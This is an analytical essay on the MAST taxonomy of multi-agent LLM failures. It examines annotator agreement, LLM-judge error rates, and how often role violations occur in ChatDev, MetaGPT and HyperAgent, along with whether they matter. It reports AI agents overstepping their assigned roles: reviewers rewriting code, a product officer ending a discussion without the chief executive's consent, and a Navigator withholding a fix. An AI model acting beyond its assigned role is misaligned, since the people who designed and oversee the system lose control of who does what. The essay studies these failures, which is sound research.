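Kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. The formula is κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader marks a failure as present in one trace out of five. If both were guessing at that rate, they would both guess "absent" on 64% of the traces and "present" on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

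In the first round, the annotators' kappa was only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements and revised the list of failure modes, rewriting some definitions and splitting or merging some modes. They then reached a kappa of 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The 0.88 that Cemri and colleagues publish is the average of these two results, so it is based on ten traces.

Using new traces each time was sensible, because people who have just argued about a trace tend to agree on it afterwards. But the same three people had revised the definitions together, so their agreement score of 0.88 shows that they understood the definitions in the same way. A newcomer with only the written text might well agree with them less.

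Even all 15 traces would be too few for role violation, because it is one of the rarest failure modes in MAST's later counts. If one trace in thirty contained a role violation, a random sample of 15 would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

The published kappa also covers all the modes together, so it could be high even if readers agreed no better than chance on one of them. Two readers who judge 14 modes in 15 traces make 210 decisions each. Suppose they agree on 30 failures, none of them role violations, and on 179 absences, and in the remaining decision one reader sees a role violation and the other doesn't. Their overall kappa is 0.98. Their kappa for role violation alone is 0, because they agree on 14 of the 15 traces, which is as often as chance would predict when one reader never uses the label.

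### A language model takes over the labelling

Cemri and colleagues expanded their collection to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, and labelling them all by hand was too slow. For the rest, they used an LLM judge, a language model that assigns failure labels in place of a person. The judge was o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, and its prompt included the definitions and some worked examples.

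The judge's decisions matched human labels 94% of the time. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked (recall), and people had marked 83% of the failures it reported (precision). Kappa was 0.77. Without the worked examples, accuracy fell to 89%, recall to 62%, precision to 68% and kappa to 0.58.

The judge's accuracy overstates how well it performs, because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The published rates imply that people marked a failure as present in only about 16% of the decisions, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 84% of the time while finding no failures. Kappa and recall are better measures of the judge's quality.

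Even a fairly accurate judge can be unreliable on a rare failure. The same rates imply that the judge wrongly reports a failure in about 3% of the cases where people see none. If this rate and the recall of 0.77 both hold for role violation, and one trace in thirty contains one, then 1,600 traces would include about 53 real cases. The judge would find 41 of them and report about 45 more that were not there, so more than half of its role-violation labels would be wrong. The true figure could be much better or worse, since the judge's error rates probably differ between failure modes and the published ones are averages. To find out, people would have to check a large sample of role-violation labels.

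Later studies have checked labels of this kind, though on other traces and usually with other judges. The closest check is in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model. An automatic judge labeled each failed run with one main MAST failure mode and any others present. Because the judge belonged to the same model family as the advisor, the researchers also checked 40 runs by hand. The judge's main label exactly matched the manual one in 35 of them (87.5%).

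The paper gives MAST's 94% as a reference point, but the two percentages measure different things. Choosing the same main failure out of 14 is harder than agreeing that most of the 14 are absent, so 87.5% may be the better result. It is still weak evidence about role violation, because 40 runs across 14 modes average fewer than three per mode.

Other studies suggest that people find such judgements harder than a kappa of 0.88 implies. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts independently labelled multi-agent runs for four kinds of error. They agreed least about whether an agent had made up a value in a long chain of deductions, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.398. The automatic judge agreed much better with the experts' majority vote, at 0.707. The paper attributes this to the experts applying different thresholds, which the vote evened out. Something similar could happen with role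 violation. One reader might object as soon as a reviewer agent suggests a line of code, and another only when it rewrites a file. A judge could then match the readers' majority even though the readers disagreed with each other.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They then talked until they agreed on every case. The unanimous labels are useful for testing software, but the first-round scores are better evidence of how clearly the traces showed which agent was responsible.

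In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of a list of failures on annotators by having them describe what went wrong before they saw the list. Three annotators read each of 200 failed debates between agents running on open-weight models. Of the errors they described in their own words, 93.4% fitted one of the list's detailed labels. When the annotators then used the list, their sets of labels for a debate overlapped by 73% on average, or by 82% when only the broad categories counted. The result doesn't test MAST, because these were debates about a shared question, but the same procedure would work for it. People who had never seen MAST could describe what a Navigator or product officer did wrong, and a second group could then decide whether the descriptions amounted to role violations.

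### The repair that the Navigator did not send

Individual cases show what such labels can miss. Two come from HyperAgent's work on SWE-bench, a test set of real bug reports from open-source software. In the task matplotlib-25433, a user of the charting library Matplotlib reported that buttons and sliders stopped responding if moving a slider caused the program to clear and redraw the figure. In the trace that Cemri and colleagues discuss, the Navigator, whose job was to search the code, also drafted a fix but left it out of its report to the Planner.

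Under MAST's full definition, a role violation may lead to an agent "behaving like another", and a Navigator that writes repairs seems to be behaving like the Editor. Yang and colleagues' definition of overstepping would also cover the draft, if the draft counts as behaviour. But the Navigator changed no file and showed the draft to no other agent. People searching for the cause of a bug often imagine the repair too, because it helps them see which lines matter, so the draft may have been part of the Navigator's search.

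If the role instructions had only a weak effect on the Navigator, that would explain why it wrote the draft. The base model's training data presumably included many bug reports followed by repairs, and instructions about searching may not override that pattern. But a model acting as a general coding assistant would normally offer its repair to whoever had asked for help, and the Navigator did not.

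Role commitment could explain why the Navigator, whose job is to search, reported only its search results, but it doesn't explain why the Navigator wrote a repair in the first place. One could combine the two explanations and say that the Navigator slipped out of its role and then returned to it before replying. That fits the trace, but almost any behaviour would fit an account in which the role is sometimes weak and sometimes strong.

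Lack of ability is another possible explanation. The Navigator may not have recognised that the draft would help the Planner, or the draft may have been wrong. Running Matplotlib's tests on the draft would show whether it was wrong.

Whether the system's design explains the omission depends on what the Planner asked. If it asked only for the code that handles sliders, the Navigator answered the request, and HyperAgent's division of labour gave it little reason to say more. If the Planner asked how to fix the bug, the omission was the Navigator's own failure. It would also help to know whether the Planner later found the same repair by itself, because the omission would then only have caused a delay.

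### A report that kept to the Navigator's job

The second HyperAgent case, pylint-6506, concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint printed a long internal error report when a user typed an option it did not recognise, although a short message would have been enough. The Navigator found the fix while reasoning about the problem, but reported only the location of the relevant code to the Planner.

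Cemri and colleagues label this a mismatch between reasoning and action. The label is understandable, since an agent that has found a solution would be expected to mention it. But if the Navigator's role is to find code and report where it is, its report did what the role required. Had it included the solution, a reader who understood the role narrowly might have marked it for doing the Planner's or the Editor's work.

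The omission also fits another MAST mode, information withholding, in which an agent fails to share something that would have helped another agent. MAST allows several labels for one trace, so this overlap is not an error, but it affects what can be concluded from label counts. Similar behaviour by the same kind of agent can count as one failure or two and appear under different names. Pitre and colleagues accept a similar overlap in their list, where the same behaviour falls under different headings depending on how it affected the debate.

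This case looks more like role commitment than the other HyperAgent case does. The Navigator had the remedy and still sent only what its job called for, much as an official might process a form and ignore the obvious problem of the person who brought it. But nothing in the case as described suggests the Navigator had any sign that its omission would harm the task. It may have been relying on the Planner, whose job is to work out the repair. The Navigator therefore resembles March and Simon's specialist more than Merton's official.

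Two simple tests could supply the missing evidence. The first is to restart the run just before the report and add a message saying that the Planner cannot find a remedy. If the Navigator then supplied the remedy, it would have lacked only information about what the Planner needed, which would suggest that the system's design caused the failure. If it sent the location again, role commitment would become a much more plausible explanation. The second test is to have the model read the same log in a fresh conversation and list everything useful for fixing the bug. If that list also omitted the remedy, the model may simply be poor at summarising its own reasoning.

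### The product officer who ended the discussion

In the earlier example of role violation, ChatDev's Chief Product Officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Cemri and colleagues describe this case in a few sentences and print no trace of it, so there is less evidence for it than for the Navigators.

ChatDev lets either agent give the ending marker once the two agree, so the product officer was allowed to give it if the chief executive had already agreed. The chief executive's last message before the marker would be the best evidence. If it had written that a desktop application sounded fine, the product officer was only recording the decision, but if it had just asked a question, the product officer ended the discussion too soon. Ending it too soon would break the rule about agreement, but an agent of equal or higher rank could break that rule in the same way.

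A product officer that ignores an open question might have a weak hold of its role, because the instruction to reach agreement had too little influence on its reply. It might equally have misread the question as approval, which would be a lack of ability. Role commitment is also conceivable, if the officer saw the choice of product as its own responsibility and the chief executive's views as an obstacle, and overstepped its role's limits to pursue its goal. But nothing in the short account supports this over the simpler explanations.

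The design made the early ending possible because the program accepts the marker without checking for consent. The program could instead accept the marker only from the chief executive, or require one from each agent. Either change would prevent the early ending whatever had caused it, including a simple misreading, so a successful fix would not show that the design was the original cause.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same marker in almost the opposite way in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*. They needed examples of ChatDev agents that kept to their roles to train a model. They selected conversations by the ending marker, which they treat as a sign that no agent had overstepped its role. Under that rule, the product officer's conversation might have been included in the training data as an example of good conduct.

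The two uses don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns whether an agent gave the marker and the other whether it had permission to give it. But they show how much a measure of role violation depends on which event a researcher counts. An agent that does another agent's work for five rounds can still end the conversation in the correct form, and one that keeps to its own job can omit the marker.

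### Why these failures count as "system design"

Cemri and colleagues classify role violation and step repetition as "system design issues" because, they argue, a well-designed system can get better results from the same model. In their experiments, ChatDev succeeded more often after they changed the role texts but kept the same model.

The researchers also connect role violation to research on high-reliability organisations, such as those that run aircraft carriers. One trait of these organisations is "extreme hierarchical differentiation", or strict ranks with distinct duties, and an agent that disobeys its role specification undermines it. The comparison may explain why the researchers saw a violation in the product officer's behaviour. They conclude that many failures come from how a system organises its agents.

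In a December 2025 post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the point more strongly, writing that failures in this category "stem from the agent's architecture and role definition". Others now cite the claim as an established result. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on agents that audit their own failures, cites such taxonomies as showing that a large share of failures comes from system design and poor coordination "rather than in the base model alone".

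The labels cannot support that conclusion, because the category name adds a cause that nobody observed in the traces. When a reader marks that an agent repeated a finished step, MAST classifies the repetition as a design issue, whatever caused it. A GPT-4 agent that kept sending the same faulty query because it didn't understand the error message would go into the same category as an agent that repeated a step because the framework had deleted the earlier result. The number of labels under "system design" therefore shows how often agents repeat steps, miss the end of a task or ignore their instructions, but not why.

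The experiments with the same model are better evidence because results improved after the design changed. But a design change, such as a stricter rule for ending ChatDev's discussions, can help even if the original cause was something else.

The post with IBM contains some evidence that the model also matters. The researchers applied MAST to ITBench, a set of tasks such as diagnosing a fault in a company's servers, and compared two models from 2025. Traces from Gemini-3-Flash contained 2.6 failure modes on average, and traces from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3. If both models ran in the same framework with the same prompts, the framework's architecture alone cannot explain the difference. However, the averages include all of MAST's categories, so most of the gap could come from categories other than system design.

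The same post says agents miss the end of a task because they lose track of where they are in it, and recommends that ordinary program code decide when to stop. On this account, the cause is mainly in the model, although the remedy is a change to the system's design. Both would fit the name "system design issues" if it meant failures that a developer can reduce by changing the system. The name would then be good practical advice rather than a claim about what causes the failures.

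Some later work treats the labels more cautiously. *Ask Your Advisor* uses them to describe which failures remain in a system, and explicitly not to attribute those failures to particular consultations with the stronger model. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis with language models, classes MAST as a static taxonomy, or a hierarchy of themes. Such a hierarchy groups similar failures but does not show how one event in a run leads to another.

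Pitre and colleagues looked for causes more directly, by comparing debates on the same questions in systems that differed in only one respect. Giving agents access to retrieved evidence reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve results, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. The large effect of evidence supports the view that a system's design matters, but mainly through the information that reaches the agents. The result for roles may not apply to ChatDev or HyperAgent, because agents in a debate all work on the same question, while a Navigator and an Editor each do a part of the job that the other needs.

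## How often these failures occur, and whether they decide the outcome

Failure labels are weak evidence about causes, but they could still show how common a failure is. In Cemri and colleagues' full set of 1,642 traces, step repetition accounts for 15.7% of all failure labels, task derailment for 7.4% and role violation for only 1.5%. A failure's share of the runs can be several times larger than its share of the labels, so these figures don't mean that agents repeat steps in about one run in six or violate their roles in one run in 67.

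### Shares of labels and shares of runs

The 14 published figures add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests they are shares of a single total rather than percentages of runs. Percentages of runs could add up to far more than 100, since one run can receive several labels.

The second version of the paper covered a little over 200 traces and reported 17.14% for step repetition and 0.50% for role violation. Its smallest figure, 0.17% for ignoring another agent's input, looks like one label out of about 600. If the total was 601, all 14 percentages match whole numbers of labels to two decimal places. This total is inferred from the percentages, but all 14 are unlikely to fit it by chance.

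| Failure mode | Second version, share of labels | Second version, labels if the total was 601 | Current version, share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% | 66 | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 0.50% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | 17.14% | 103 | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | 3.33% | 20 | 2.8% |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | 9.82% | 59 | 12.4% |
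| Conversation reset | 2.33% | 14 | 2.2% |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 11.65% | 70 | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | 7.15% | 43 | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | 1.66% | 10 | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% | 1 | 1.9% |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.98% | 84 | 13.2% |
| Premature termination | 7.82% | 47 | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 6.82% | 41 | 8.2% |
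| Incorrect verification | 6.66% | 40 | 9.1% |

So the 0.50% for role violation probably represents three labels, although the same version of the paper lists it as one of two "commonly observed" failure modes. Step repetition had 103 labels, and a run can receive each label only once, so agents repeated steps in about half of the roughly 200 runs.

For another 400 runs, Cemri and colleagues report how many runs had each failure, which is enough to calculate both percentages. Half of these runs used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model from 2024, and half used CodeLlama-7B, a much smaller one from 2023. Each combination of model and framework had 100 runs. The table below shows the number of runs with each failure, followed in brackets by that failure's share of all labels for the combination.

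| | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role violation | 4 (1.4%) | 1 (0.5%) | 45 (5.6%) | 12 (2.1%) |
| Step repetition | 96 (32.8%) | 35 (16.4%) | 97 (12.1%) | 99 (17.1%) |
| Task derailment | 9 (3.1%) | 0 | 76 (9.5%) | 57 (9.8%) |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | 94 (32.1%) | 3 (1.4%) | 97 (12.1%) | 76 (13.1%) |
| All labels | 293 | 213 | 801 | 580 |

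Role violation occurred in 45 of the 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama. It made up 5.6% of the 801 failure labels the judge gave those runs, because the average run had eight different failures.

A failure's share of the labels can also stay about the same when its frequency changes a lot. In MetaGPT, repetition occurred in 35 runs with Qwen and 99 with CodeLlama, but its share hardly differed because CodeLlama also had many more failures of other kinds. In ChatDev, by contrast, repetition was about equally common with both models, but its share was 32.8% with Qwen and 12.1% with CodeLlama.

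CodeLlama may also explain why the figure for role violation rose from 0.50% to 1.5% between the two versions of the paper. A public release of the labels, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, contains 1,242 traces, all from GPT-4o or Claude. The 400 traces missing from the full set of 1,642 are probably the Qwen and CodeLlama runs. If the other 1,242 runs averaged three labels each, as in the second version, the full set has about 5,600 labels, including about 84 for role violation. Of these, 57 come from CodeLlama's runs.

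Role violation would then have occurred in less than 2% of the remaining 1,442 runs. This is below the judge's average false-alarm rate of about 3%, so for models larger than CodeLlama-7B, the labels show little more than that role violation, as MAST defines it, was rare. On the same assumption of three labels per run, agents repeated steps in just over half of all 1,642 runs and derailed in about a quarter.

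Even these higher figures leave out a related kind of waste. In one trace from AppWorld, the orchestrator and a Spotify agent took ten rounds to fetch ten songs, although a single call could have returned them all. Each round produced a new song, so the agents did not repeat a finished step. Cemri and colleagues left such inefficiency out of MAST so that the taxonomy would cover only failures that affect the correctness of the result.

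### Two models in two frameworks

The 400 runs also allow a rough comparison of ability and design. Role violation was much rarer with the stronger model, falling from 45 runs to four in ChatDev and from 12 to one in MetaGPT. Both a weak hold of the role and a lack of ability predict this. The framework seems to matter as well, because CodeLlama violated its roles in 45 runs in ChatDev but in only 12 in MetaGPT. (With Qwen, four against one is too small a difference to interpret.)

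However, CodeLlama failed more often than Qwen in nearly every way. All 14 failure modes were more common in ChatDev, and 12 were more common in MetaGPT, where only premature termination was less common. CodeLlama's role violations may therefore be a by-product of a general breakdown. In ChatDev, its agents lost the conversation history in 46 runs, compared with one for Qwen, and restarted the conversation in 50, compared with two. An agent that no longer follows the conversation will probably not keep to its role either, however much influence the role specification has.

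Repetition depended on the combination of model and framework. With Qwen, repetition was far less common in MetaGPT than in ChatDev (35 runs compared with 96), but with CodeLlama the framework made no difference. MetaGPT's design apparently reduces repetition only if the model is good enough to work within it.

Almost all ChatDev runs with CodeLlama and Qwen contained repeated steps, but ChatDev does not make repetition inevitable. Cemri and colleagues also report on 30 other ChatDev runs, and the judge found repetition in only six of them. Those runs probably used GPT-4o, the only model the public release lists for ChatDev, and their tasks may have been easier. A run gets the same label whether it repeats one step or twenty, so Qwen may have repeated far fewer steps than CodeLlama even though repetition was found in about as many of its runs.

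Some events probably fall under two labels, because agents that don't stop when the work is finished have little left to do except repeat it. With Qwen in ChatDev, 96 runs had repetition and 94 had a missed ending, so at least 90 had both.

Comparisons with other models partly support the idea that a system's design affects how it fails. With GPT-4o on a set of programming tasks, MetaGPT had fewer "system design" failures than ChatDev but considerably more verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's operating procedures keep agents to their instructions, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors. The pattern was the same with Qwen: MetaGPT had 51 "system design" labels to ChatDev's 230, and 130 verification labels to ChatDev's 29. With CodeLlama, the gap in "system design" labels was smaller, at 304 for MetaGPT and 361 for ChatDev, and MetaGPT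 no longer had more verification failures.

In MetaGPT, GPT-4o had substantially fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude was newer and generally the better programmer. Cemri and colleagues think GPT-4o may be better at following instructions in this setting. If so, a model can improve at programming without following a framework's instructions more closely.

The number of failures also depends on the task. Cemri and colleagues used AG2 and GPT-4o throughout and found an average of 0.53 "system design" labels per run on school mathematics problems, 1.06 on general knowledge questions and 1.19 on olympiad problems. The number of these failures therefore does not measure the quality of a design alone. A design that works on easy problems may fail on hard ones, or the model may struggle with them.

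### Role overstepping in 43% of tasks

Yang and colleagues report a much higher figure than MAST's 1.5%. They ran ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 software development tasks and found role overstepping in 512 of them (42.67%), counting every task in which at least one agent did another role's work. There were 987 such outputs, an average of almost two per affected task.

For each output, GPT-4o received the definitions of all the roles and judged whether the agent had done work that belonged to another role. Suggestions and criticism did not count, so a reviewer could recommend a new function but would overstep its role by adding an updated version of the program. GPT-4o's verdicts matched manual labels in 96% to 100% of the outputs checked for each role.

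In MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024, the rate was 25.33%. Both the framework and the model differ, so this does not show that MetaGPT is better at keeping agents in their roles.

Within the Qwen family, larger models overstepped less. In ChatDev, the rate was 35.8% for the model with 14 billion parameters (14B) and 55.9% for one that Yang and colleagues call "2.5B". Qwen2.5 has no model of that size. The nearest ones have 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the "2.5" may come from the name of the series. Both are smaller than the 14B model, so the trend is the same either way, and it agrees with the comparison of Qwen and CodeLlama. But doubling the size from 7B to 14B lowered the rate by only about seven percentage points.

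The differences between roles are much larger. Before the main test, Yang and colleagues ran both frameworks with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 other programming tasks and counted overstepping separately for each role.

| Framework | Role | Overstepping rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Chief Executive Officer | 35.7% |
| ChatDev | Chief Product Officer | 31.9% |
| ChatDev | Code Reviewer | 18.5% |
| ChatDev | Programmer | 1.4% |
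| ChatDev | Chief Technology Officer | 1.2% |
| ChatDev | Software Test Engineer | 0.7% |
| MetaGPT | Product Manager | 19.2% |
| MetaGPT | Project Manager | 15.7% |
| MetaGPT | QA Engineer | 2.1% |
| MetaGPT | Architect | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | Engineer | 0.6% |

These figures are among the most informative about causes, because the same model plays every role. It follows the Programmer's role specification 98.6% of the time, so it has the general ability to follow role specifications. The chief executive's rate of 35.7% must therefore be due to something about the role itself, such as its wording, its place in the workflow or the kind of work it forbids.

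One plausible reason is that the model tends to write code whenever someone mentions a program. Writing code is a Programmer's or an Engineer's job, so the habit only counts as overstepping in roles such as chief executive or reviewer. On this explanation, the agent would be holding its role weakly and slipping towards the behaviour of a general coding assistant. Role commitment would explain the overstepping less easily, because a chief executive that writes functions is hardly pursuing a chief executive's goals.

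The Chief Technology Officer does not fit this account, because it is also a manager but overstepped in only 1.2% of tasks. Perhaps ChatDev's script gives it fewer chances to write code, or perhaps its broad job description covers most of what it does. Counting each role's outputs would help to decide between these explanations, because an agent that speaks more often in each run has more chances to overstep.

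### Where the gap comes from

The 1.5% and 42.67% figures differ for several reasons. The easiest to correct for is that the first is a percentage of failure labels and the second is a percentage of runs. If runs average about three labels, a failure that makes up 1.5% of the labels occurs in roughly 5% of the runs, which still leaves a gap of more than eightfold.

Differences between the models explain some of the gap. Most of MAST's traces come from GPT-4o and Claude, which are far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B. CodeLlama-7B is closer in size to Qwen2.5-7B, and in ChatDev it violated its roles in 45 of 100 runs, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 42.67%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because CodeLlama did so badly at everything else.

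But model size cannot fully explain the difference. In the same framework, Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 35.8% of tasks with Qwen2.5-14B, while MAST's judge found role violation in 4% of runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The Qwen rates fell by about 20 percentage points between the smallest model and 14B, so a further fall of 32 points by 32B would be surprisingly steep. The 32B model is a programming version, and the tasks may differ, but how the studies defined and judged these failures probably explains most of the gap.

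A ChatDev reviewer that rewrites a function clearly oversteps its role under the definition that Yang and colleagues use, but may not violate it under MAST's. MAST's judge also has a broader task, since it checks a whole trace for 14 failures at once. The other judge reads one agent's output to answer a single question, and is likely to detect a few lines of code that do not belong there.

Judging the same traces under both definitions would show how much each of these differences contributes. Until someone does this, 42.67% is the better estimate of how often a small model in ChatDev does another role's work, and MAST's figure is better for comparing role violation with other failures. Neither figure can be generalized to all multi-agent systems, because the rate depends heavily on the model and the role.

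### Do runs with these failures end badly more often?

How often a failure occurs does not by itself show how much it affects the outcome. To investigate this, Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs, without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. The published percentages imply 10 successful and 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs for MetaGPT. The table gives the numbers of runs that correspond to these percentages.

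| | ChatDev, 10 successful | ChatDev, 20 failed | MetaGPT, 12 successful | MetaGPT, 18 failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step repetition | 2 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (16.7%) | 4 (22.2%) |
| Task derailment | 1 (10%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (5.6%) |
| Unawareness of termination conditions | 0 | 2 (10%) | 0 | 2 (11.1%) |
| Incorrect verification | 2 (20%) | 5 (25%) | 2 (16.7%) | 5 (27.8%) |

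In ChatDev, repetition was as common in successful runs as in failed ones. This is some evidence that repetition doesn't usually ruin a run, but the sample is very small. Repetition occurred in two of the ten successful runs, so the true rate for successful runs could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The same runs provide no evidence about whether role violation affects the outcome, because it did not occur in any of the 60.

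Cemri and colleagues suggest that missed endings and information withholding are critical errors, very likely to derail a task, because both appeared only in failed runs. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Of the 60 runs, 38 failed and four had a missed ending. All four would fall among the failures about 15% of the time by chance. Information withholding occurred in two runs, and both would be failures about 40% of the time by chance.

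Successful runs had about one failure label each, compared with about 1.3 for failed runs. A label is therefore weak evidence about whether the program will work. In a successful run, the agents may have corrected the error later, or the error may have involved a detail that the test of success did not cover.

Research on single agents adds a larger comparison, which is useful because there are few studies of teams of agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brought together 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, and only two of them were primarily about coordination between agents.

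Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, had a single agent use tools to search logs and measurements for the cause of faults in a company's computer systems. They then applied MAST's labels to the agent's traces. With Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, step repetition occurred in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones.

Incorrect verification, by contrast, was much more common in failed runs. It occurred in 14% of Gemini's successful runs and 66% of its failed ones. The gap was also wide for two open models, Kimi K2 (43% against 83%) and GPT-OSS-120B (50% against 94%). The labels can therefore be used to tell successful runs from failed ones, so the result for repetition is less likely to be noise. Part of the gap for verification may come from how the label is defined, though, since an agent that checks a wrong diagnosis and approves it has almost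 necessarily verified incorrectly, and its run has also failed.

Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition is natural when exploring a problem. An investigator who rereads a log after finding a new clue may be working sensibly. But when they examined repeated tool calls, they found no evidence of such productive rereading. Most repeats came from agents retrying a failed call without correcting it. The suggestion and the finding could both be true, since MAST's label covers more than identical tool calls. An agent may also repeat several calls needlessly and still reach the right answer, in which case the repetition wastes only time and money.

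The 71% also needs careful interpretation because agents that persist have more opportunities to repeat themselves than agents that give up early, and persistence may help them succeed. Repetition would then be more common among successful runs even if each repeated step did slight harm. Hard tasks could create the opposite bias, since they can cause both repetition and failure. Separating these effects would require comparing runs of similar length on the same task.

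The paper also reports overall percentages for all 14 failure modes and presents them as rates in its own traces. These percentages match MAST's apart from rounding, including 15.7% for repetition and 1.5% for role violation, so they do not count as a second measurement. They include 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although the agent in this study did not work with any others. Jha and colleagues nonetheless rely on them when they claim that their new design eliminates the two categories behind more than two-thirds of the observed failures. The figures for particular models, such as the 71% and 59%, appear to be their own.

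Yang and colleagues still provide the main comparison of role overstepping by outcome, but they do not separate the effect of overstepping from that of task difficulty. The newest base models in any of these comparisons date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to models released in 2026.

### One decisive error or a chain of errors

Some researchers look within a single failed run for the error that decided its outcome, rather than comparing many runs. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. In Who&When, from 2025, a language model reads the trace and names the agent and the step responsible for the failure. CHIEF and AgentRx are two of its successors, both from 2026. In CHIEF, the model draws a graph of causes and then screens them by asking what would have happened otherwise. AgentRx combines the model's judgement with evidence about which constraints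 the agent broke.

These methods mostly look for one decisive error, which affects how they would treat repetition. For example, a Navigator might search for a function under the wrong name, find nothing and repeat the search eight times. The wrong name is the obvious decisive error, and the eight repeats are its consequence. But if the repeats used up the run's time limit, they also contributed to the failure, because an agent that had stopped after two could still have tried something else. Naming a single step leaves out that contribution. Choosing the step is also hard for people, as the moderate agreement between annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* showed.

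Hou and colleagues instead examine how one error leads to another. There is reason to expect such links in MAST's data, where some failure modes correlate at up to 0.63. Their method first looks for pairs of errors in which A tends to come before B and B is more common when A is present. Two quantities measure this:

Prec(*A*, *B*) = share of the traces with both errors in which *A* comes first

Δ(*A*, *B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) − *P*(*B* | no *A*)

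Take 100 invented runs, with repetition in 50 of them. Agents then miss the ending in 30 of those 50 runs, but in only ten of the 50 without repetition. The difference is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If repetition came first in 24 of the 30 runs with both errors, the precedence is 0.8. The strength of the link is the square root of the product, √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.57. (Traces in which both errors start at the same step do not count towards the precedence.)

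Such a link can still arise without one error causing the other. For example, a very long conversation might lead first to repetition and later to a missed ending. Hou and colleagues therefore test the most promising links by changing the trace. A language model rewrites the step that contains the earlier error, A, to remove it, and the run continues from there. One judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether the later error, B, still occurs. If B becomes rarer by more than a set amount, the researchers treat the link as causal.

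This is a better test than counting labels, but it can miss some effects of repetition because the researchers keep the results of all tool calls as they were in the original run. If an agent without the repeated search would have opened a different file, the continuation can't show what it would have found there. The test measures only how the repetition affects the outcome through the agent's reasoning.

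The links helped judges find errors in most cases. On MAST's traces, GPT-OSS-120B improved from 17.84 to 27.21 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Its recall almost doubled, from 9.47% to 18.74%, but it still missed more than four-fifths of the labelled errors. A Qwen-family model's score fell slightly. The improvement is modest evidence that errors occur in recurring sequences. It may be somewhat inflated, because Hou and colleagues derived the links from all the annotated traces and their method also gives the judge a second look at the trace.

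Neither the links nor the rewritten traces show whether an error decides the outcome, because the test stops at the next error. Researchers could extend the test by removing the repeated step or the reviewer's unauthorised code, letting the agents continue with working tools, and then testing the finished programs. If the finished programs worked more often than those from unaltered continuations from the same point, the error had contributed to the failure.

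## Experiments that try to keep agents in role

Removing one error from a finished trace takes a lot of work for each run. Several teams have instead tried to prevent role violations from the start and then compared the finished programs. If role violations do much damage, preventing them should improve the programs. The changes needed to keep agents in role may also show why they left it.

### New prompts and a new workflow for ChatDev

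Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, using GPT-4o as the base model throughout. They tested each version on 32 requests for small programs, such as a body mass index calculator and a two-player chess game. The original ChatDev completed 8 of them (25.0%), the version with rewritten role prompts completed 11 (34.4%), and the version with a new workflow completed 13 (40.6%).

Three or five extra successes could be luck, even in the most favourable case, where each new version solved every task the original had solved plus the extra ones. If the changes had no effect and a coin toss decided which version solved each extra task, the same version would solve all three a quarter of the time and all five about 6% of the time. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises from OpenAI, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new workflow, though there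 was little room for improvement.

The new prompts were partly a response to the product officer that ended discussions early. The chief executive now has the authority to make final decisions and end conversations. The Code Reviewer's prompt no longer has the ambiguous line about fixing bugs, and its instructions are to identify issues and suggest improvements. The prompts also define who reports to whom.

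The new prompts' changes to authority and job limits could help agents keep to their roles. But the Software Test Engineer's prompt also tells it to check edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones. A tester that follows this instruction will find more bugs even if every agent was already keeping to its role. Cemri and colleagues connect the gain of 9.4 percentage points with the chief executive's final say in one passage and credit better role specifications alone in another. Because the printed prompts changed authority, job limits and checking together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

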